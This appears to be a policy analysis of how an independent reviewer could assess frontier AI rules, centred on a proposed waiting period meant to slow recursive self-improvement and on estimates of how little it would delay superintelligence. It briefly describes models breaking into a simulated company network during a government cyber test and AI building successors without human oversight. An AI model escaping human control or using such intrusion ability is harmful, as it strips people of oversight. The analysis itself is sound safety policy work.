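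The economist John Harsanyi had earlier objected that maximin would stop a person from flying to a much better job because the plane might crash. Sunstein's limits on cost help avoid such absurd results. But someone still has to decide when protection costs too much, which is hard without some idea of how likely the disaster is.

Other critics say that officials can't avoid probabilities, because every choice implies one. On the payoffs in the table, a government that prefers licensing to testing is acting as if the chance of danger were above 7.7 per cent, unless it gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. This is a good reason to publish the threshold, but it doesn't provide better evidence about whether the actual chance is above or below it.

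The possible gains may also be extraordinary. Suppose AI in the benign world is worth 100 times as much as in the table, so the payoffs there become 10,000, 9,500 and 7,000. The largest regret from licensing is now 3,000, compared with 500 from testing, so minimax regret leads to testing. Maximin still leads to licensing because it depends only on each option's worst outcome.

Precaution makes most sense when protection is cheap and the loss is permanent. In the original table, testing costs 5 in the benign world and prevents 600 of loss in the dangerous one. Moving from testing to licensing costs another 25 and prevents another 300. Sunstein's argument therefore supports testing much more strongly than it supports the extra step of licensing.

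### What a published analysis should show

There is little experience to show which method works best for AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways of choosing between options in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, including robust decision making, decision trees and scoring against several criteria. They found that the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "remains largely untested". They consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit when uncertainty is high and many harms have no price. The methods may still work, but a reviewer can't yet point to an AI rule that they improved.

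Ziosi and colleagues also describe how other industries set limits on risk. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable. Such limits are useful when engineers can estimate how often a system will fail. Frontier AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. These thresholds are easier to test but only loosely connected to the harm that might follow.

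A reviewer should therefore publish a range of probabilities and say whose estimates they are. If experts' estimates in the invented example ran from 1 to 6 per cent, the reviewer could recommend testing, explain that it has the highest expected value if the probability is between 0.8 and 7.7 per cent, and acknowledge that minimax regret favours licensing. Readers who reject the experts' range could then see what their own estimate implies.

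The reviewer should also say what evidence would change the advice.

| New evidence | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| Experts' range rises to between 5 and 20% | Testing is no longer best across the whole range |
| Testing leaves a loss of 700, not 400 | Testing is best only between 1.6 and 4% |
| Licensing costs half as much in the benign world | Licensing is best above 3.2%, not 7.7% |

Officials can collect some of this evidence without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. They could hide known faults in a model and count how many outside testers find, or ask companies to record what a trial licence application costs them.

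The advice also needs a date for the next review. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't rely on a single forecast of AI progress to 2030 and should keep revising their approach. The Colorado River's managers plan to reset their rules about every two years. New AI models can appear within months, so a reviewer would have to check the thresholds more often than that and name in advance the test results or incidents that would trigger an earlier review.

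## What a reviewer of frontier AI policy would need

A reviewer of frontier AI policy would have to work quickly, understand the models, withstand pressure from ministers and companies, and influence some decisions made abroad. Several people have proposed bodies that would meet some of these requirements. No existing plan meets all of them, so a design that does would have to be inferred from the record of past reviewers.

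### Proposals so far

South Australia's royal commission on AI is already at work. According to Xinhua's *South Australia announces major inquiry into AI* (2026), Premier Peter Malinauskas planned for it to start in October 2026 and report by July 2027. He called unchecked AI a "material risk" to the way society operates. TIC's en la Web's *Comisión real sobre IA en Australia* (2026) names the three commissioners as Iain Ross, a former federal judge; Kate Pounder, who used to run the Tech Council of Australia; and Christopher Manning, a professor of machine learning.

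The panel has more technical knowledge than most inquiry panels. Laina Chan, a barrister who runs a legal AI company, told Mitchell that a royal commission might not be the best mechanism but would get the discussion started. She wants it to work out when people can safely rely on AI for legal or medical advice. That question would suit a state inquiry, because South Australia runs hospitals and courts. The state has much less influence over how a Californian company trains a model. The timing is also awkward, since the federal government planned to bring its own AI legislation to Parliament in early 2027, months before the commission has to report.

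The Gradient Institute proposed a permanent national body that would advise on industrial policy as well as regulation. The body would supply the science that productivity commissioners lack, but Gradient didn't explain how it would weigh costs or how the law would protect it from ministers.

Parliaments can also require a review by law. Australia's 2018 law on sharing GST revenue and Britain's 2025 data law both required analysis that ministers might have preferred to avoid. An AI law could include a similar requirement.

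### A quick opinion and a slow review

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but the comparison is fair. The Productivity Commission's data and digital inquiry took 362 days, and the government's rapid review after the Medicare incident took about two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, 41 days after Opus 4.7. At that pace, a company could release eight more models during the inquiry and one during the review.

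A new model doesn't always change the policy question, and the pace can slow. Still, a reviewer who needs a year for every answer will often be describing old models. A two-speed design, which is an inference from the Australian and European cases, could work as follows:

1. Before the government decides on a rule or subsidy, the reviewer has 30 days to publish a short opinion. It covers the main options, a rough range of costs, and the probability of disaster at which the advice would change.
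2. In an emergency the government acts first, and the reviewer publishes the opinion within 30 days afterwards.
3. Six months after the policy takes effect, a full review begins, with submissions, a draft and hearings. It reports nine months later.
4. A serious incident or a test result named in the opinion brings the full review forward.
5. If Parliament doesn't vote on the policy within three months of the report, a subsidy ends. A safety rule continues for one more year.

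The last step treats subsidies and safety rules differently because the risks differ if Parliament is too busy to renew them. A company loses some money when a subsidy lapses, but when a safety rule lapses, the protection disappears without anyone having decided to remove it.

Thirty days is enough to catch some mistakes, such as the arithmetic error in the European Commission's paper on the AI omnibus. But a quick opinion may be shallow, and a minister could quote it as if it were full approval. Companies with lawyers on staff can respond within days, while a small charity may not hear about the proposal in time. The reviewer could reduce these problems, but not remove them, by refusing to give a pass mark and by listing everything it hadn't had time to examine.

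### Testing the models and costing the rules

A team of thirteen carried out the data and digital inquiry. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards. A reviewer can't match that staffing, so it would have to rely on a government safety institute for technical work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models but cannot stop companies from releasing them. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was US$168. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

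No economist could have run that test. But the test leaves open three questions that are ordinary work for a productivity review body: how many real companies have networks as weak as the one tested, what a break-in would cost them, and whether a rule for AI developers would prevent more damage than helping hospitals fix their own systems.

The Australian AI Safety Institute has a similar mandate but is much newer, so an Australian reviewer would probably depend on British results at first. The two kinds of body could divide the work like this (the division is an inference, not official policy):

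| Question | Safety institute | Productivity review body |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Runs the tests | Estimates what the results mean for businesses and the public |
| How likely is serious harm? | Collects experts' estimates and their reasons | Works out which estimates would change the advice |
| What would a rule cost? | Explains what compliance involves | Estimates the cost and who would bear it |
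| Did the rule work? | Repeats the tests | Compares the improvement with the cost |

Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems in managing frontier AI risk into scientific disagreements, conflicts between AI companies' practices and established methods, and agreed practices that companies implement badly. Only technical researchers can settle the scientific disagreements. An economist can help with bad implementation by finding out why companies neglect an agreed practice and what it would cost to make them follow it.

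Developers keep much of the relevant evidence confidential, including unreleased models, training methods and how they use their computing power. Some of it would help rivals or attackers, but a reviewer would need some of it, such as evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a study by the evaluator METR that found AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, an estimate METR thought was too low, and an Anthropic staff survey in which the average estimate was 4 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

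Access should narrow this range. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The next month METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A safety institute could give the full evidence to commissioners with security clearance and publish a range for everyone else. The public would then have to trust a finding it couldn't check, so the institute could pay another evaluator to repeat a sample of its tests and publish any disagreement. An institute that tests models by invitation also has a reason not to upset the companies that invite it. A legal right of access would deal with this better than relying on goodwill.

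### Who can start a review, and who must answer it

To cover policies that ministers would rather not refer, a law could let a parliamentary committee request reviews too, and could make some of them automatic. The triggers might be a new binding rule for frontier developers, a subsidy above $500 million, or an incident as serious as an AI agent entering a government system. (Sums are in Australian dollars unless marked US$.)

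Parliament could set the reviewer's budget for five years at a time, which would make it harder for a government to punish an unwelcome report. This wouldn't save a reviewer that had lost the support of one side of politics, as New Zealand's commission did. A levy on AI companies could also fund the reviewer, but the reviewer's budget would then depend on the size of the industry it was reviewing.

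Industry influence is a problem no matter who funds the reviewer. In The Point, Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance writes that Australian parliamentarians gave AI companies "free rein to advertise" at a hearing on AI. She was more concerned that the parliamentarians neglected harms that were already happening, such as fake sexual images and discrimination in hiring. A frontier AI reviewer could easily repeat this mistake, because it would focus mostly on catastrophes and the companies know the most about the models.

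A reviewer that excluded everyone with industry experience would know too little about the industry. Pounder's appointment in South Australia is defensible for this reason, even though the Tech Council represents technology companies. Rather than exclude such people, a reviewer could publish a record of its meetings, state what each participant stood to gain or lose, and pay for independent work on claims that only one side could afford to research.

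The government should also have to accept or reject each recommendation, perhaps within 90 days, and give its reasons. A minister could meet this duty with vague reasons, but voters would at least know which advice the government had rejected before the next incident.

Ministers could reasonably object that nobody elected this reviewer, and that an adviser with a protected budget and its own choice of subjects is a political actor. Banks thought governments would soon abolish a body that commented on whatever it liked. Published triggers would partly address the objection because they would limit the reviewer's freedom as well as the minister's. The reviewer would still have no power to block a decision.

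### Influence from outside the leading countries

Although an Australian reviewer can't do much about how OpenAI trains its next model, it can affect the duties that companies must meet to operate in Australia, what the government buys, which data centres the government approves, and how well hospitals and banks defend themselves. Better defences help against an attack from any country, including one that ignores Australian law, but they are easy to overlook in a debate about frontier rules.

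A joint review by several countries could have more influence. The countries could share one set of technical tests, and each could then work out its own costs and benefits. The International AI Safety Report has already produced a shared account of the science, though agreeing on policy is harder. In September 2026 the main developers backed Amodei's call for slower progress, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes policymakers around the world as struggling to reach a consensus.

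A review that needed every country's agreement would probably be slow and bland, and Washington could ignore it. A small group of countries that let its members publish dissents would be more practical. It would have most influence where its members could act together, for example by refusing to buy models from companies that hadn't passed the shared tests, though this depends on whether the group buys enough to matter to those companies.

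The United States and China have started with a narrower goal, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps towards it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. An outside reviewer could use such reports but couldn't force the two governments to share them.

### Amodei's waiting period

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined an American law for frontier AI companies, which any reviewer would find hard to assess. The law would have five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a power to hold back models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

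Under the speed limit, a company that trains a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, though its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds this. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

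### How much time the wait would buy

Two analyses published within days of the essay estimate the effect: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| What the wait would delay | 14-day wait | 60-day or longer wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
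| AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland's figures are also the middle of a very wide range, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

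The delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one is held back. If a company produces a new model every six weeks, a 60-day wait keeps its researchers one or two models behind.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not delay superintelligence by that long. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays it by about 2.1 days. At that ratio, a one-year delay would take a wait of almost six months. It would probably take longer, because the ratio is already down from about 2.6 for a 14-day wait.

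Companies might also be able to avoid the rule. It would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. A reviewer would therefore first ask how the rule defines "significantly greater".

### What companies would do with the time

A delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time well. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says this helped the company move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay.

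*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right. A company can lose a good part of its commercial lead in six weeks without AI progress slowing much, because its researchers and rivals keep working.

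Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would require a deal with China. If so, the waiting period would mostly be useful as practice in slowing down. That could still be valuable, though a reviewer would struggle to put a dollar figure on it.

### What the wait would cost

The main cost of waiting is that AI's benefits arrive later. If the Productivity Commission's forecast gain of $116 billion a year built up evenly over a decade and the wait delayed all of it by four months, Australia would lose about $38 billion over the ten years. At the official value of a life, the wait would break even if it reduced the total chance of every Australian dying by about 1 in 4,200.

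This $38 billion is an illustration, not a forecast. It is probably much too high for ordinary business uses, because companies could still sell a new model during the wait and most of the Commission's gain comes from adopting AI rather than inventing better versions. The figure also leaves out medicine. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the wait delayed such a cure by four months, some patients would die as a result.

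A delay could also let less careful developers catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American companies rarely lead China by more than six to twelve months. A four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too.

Enforcement should take comparatively little effort. A company would have to record which models its researchers use, and evaluators inside the company could check the records. Research that improves both safety and capability would be harder to handle. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, and a company under pressure would be tempted to label as much of its research as possible as safety work.

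### A 30-day opinion

A reviewer could fit the case on one page. The judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence above.

| Issue | Best evidence | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: more time for safety work | A delay of roughly two to five months in one group's model | How much risk falls for each extra month |
| Benefit: experience of slowing down | Anthropic's 14-day trial | Whether rivals would cooperate |
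| Cost: later economic and medical gains | The Commission's GDP forecast, as a rough guide | What the newest models would have discovered |
| Cost: a smaller lead over China | Amodei's estimate of 6–12 months | Whether China would also slow down |
| Weak point: small improvements | The word "significantly" in the proposal | How an agency would measure the difference |

The opinion would also compare the wait with other policies. One is to rely on liability, making companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it isn't enough, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that companies' incentives would still be wrong. That seems right for catastrophes. Another is a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland favours over judging each model's safety. A cap could slow research with old models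 as well as new ones, so it might gain more time, but with greater drawbacks.

Amodei would let American states set stricter rules than the federal government. For most regulations, a reviewer would worry about companies having to follow fifty different laws. Waiting periods are simpler, because a company that waits 90 days to satisfy one state also satisfies any state that requires 60.

On this evidence, a reviewer could reasonably support a 60-day wait as a trial if Congress defines which models it covers and companies publish the safety work they did during it. The likely delay is modest, the government can easily end the rule, and the break-even reduction in risk is small enough to be plausible to someone who thinks the danger is serious. The reviewer shouldn't accept that the wait would by itself stop AI progress from getting out of control. A reader who puts the total risk from AI well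 below 1 in 4,200 would reject even the trial if the $38 billion cost were right.

Congress may never adopt these proposals. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they were received coolly outside Anthropic. An Australian reviewer's opinion would have little effect on Congress, but it could help Australian ministers decide whether to ask companies that sell to the government for the same wait.

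The full review could then measure how much the newest model speeds up researchers, which was only a guess in the first opinion. Evaluators inside a company could give one group of researchers the newest model and another group the previous one, and compare how quickly they work. The company would need an exemption from the wait to run this test. If the two groups worked at almost the same speed, a 60-day wait would be achieving very little, and the agency would have to lengthen it or try something else.
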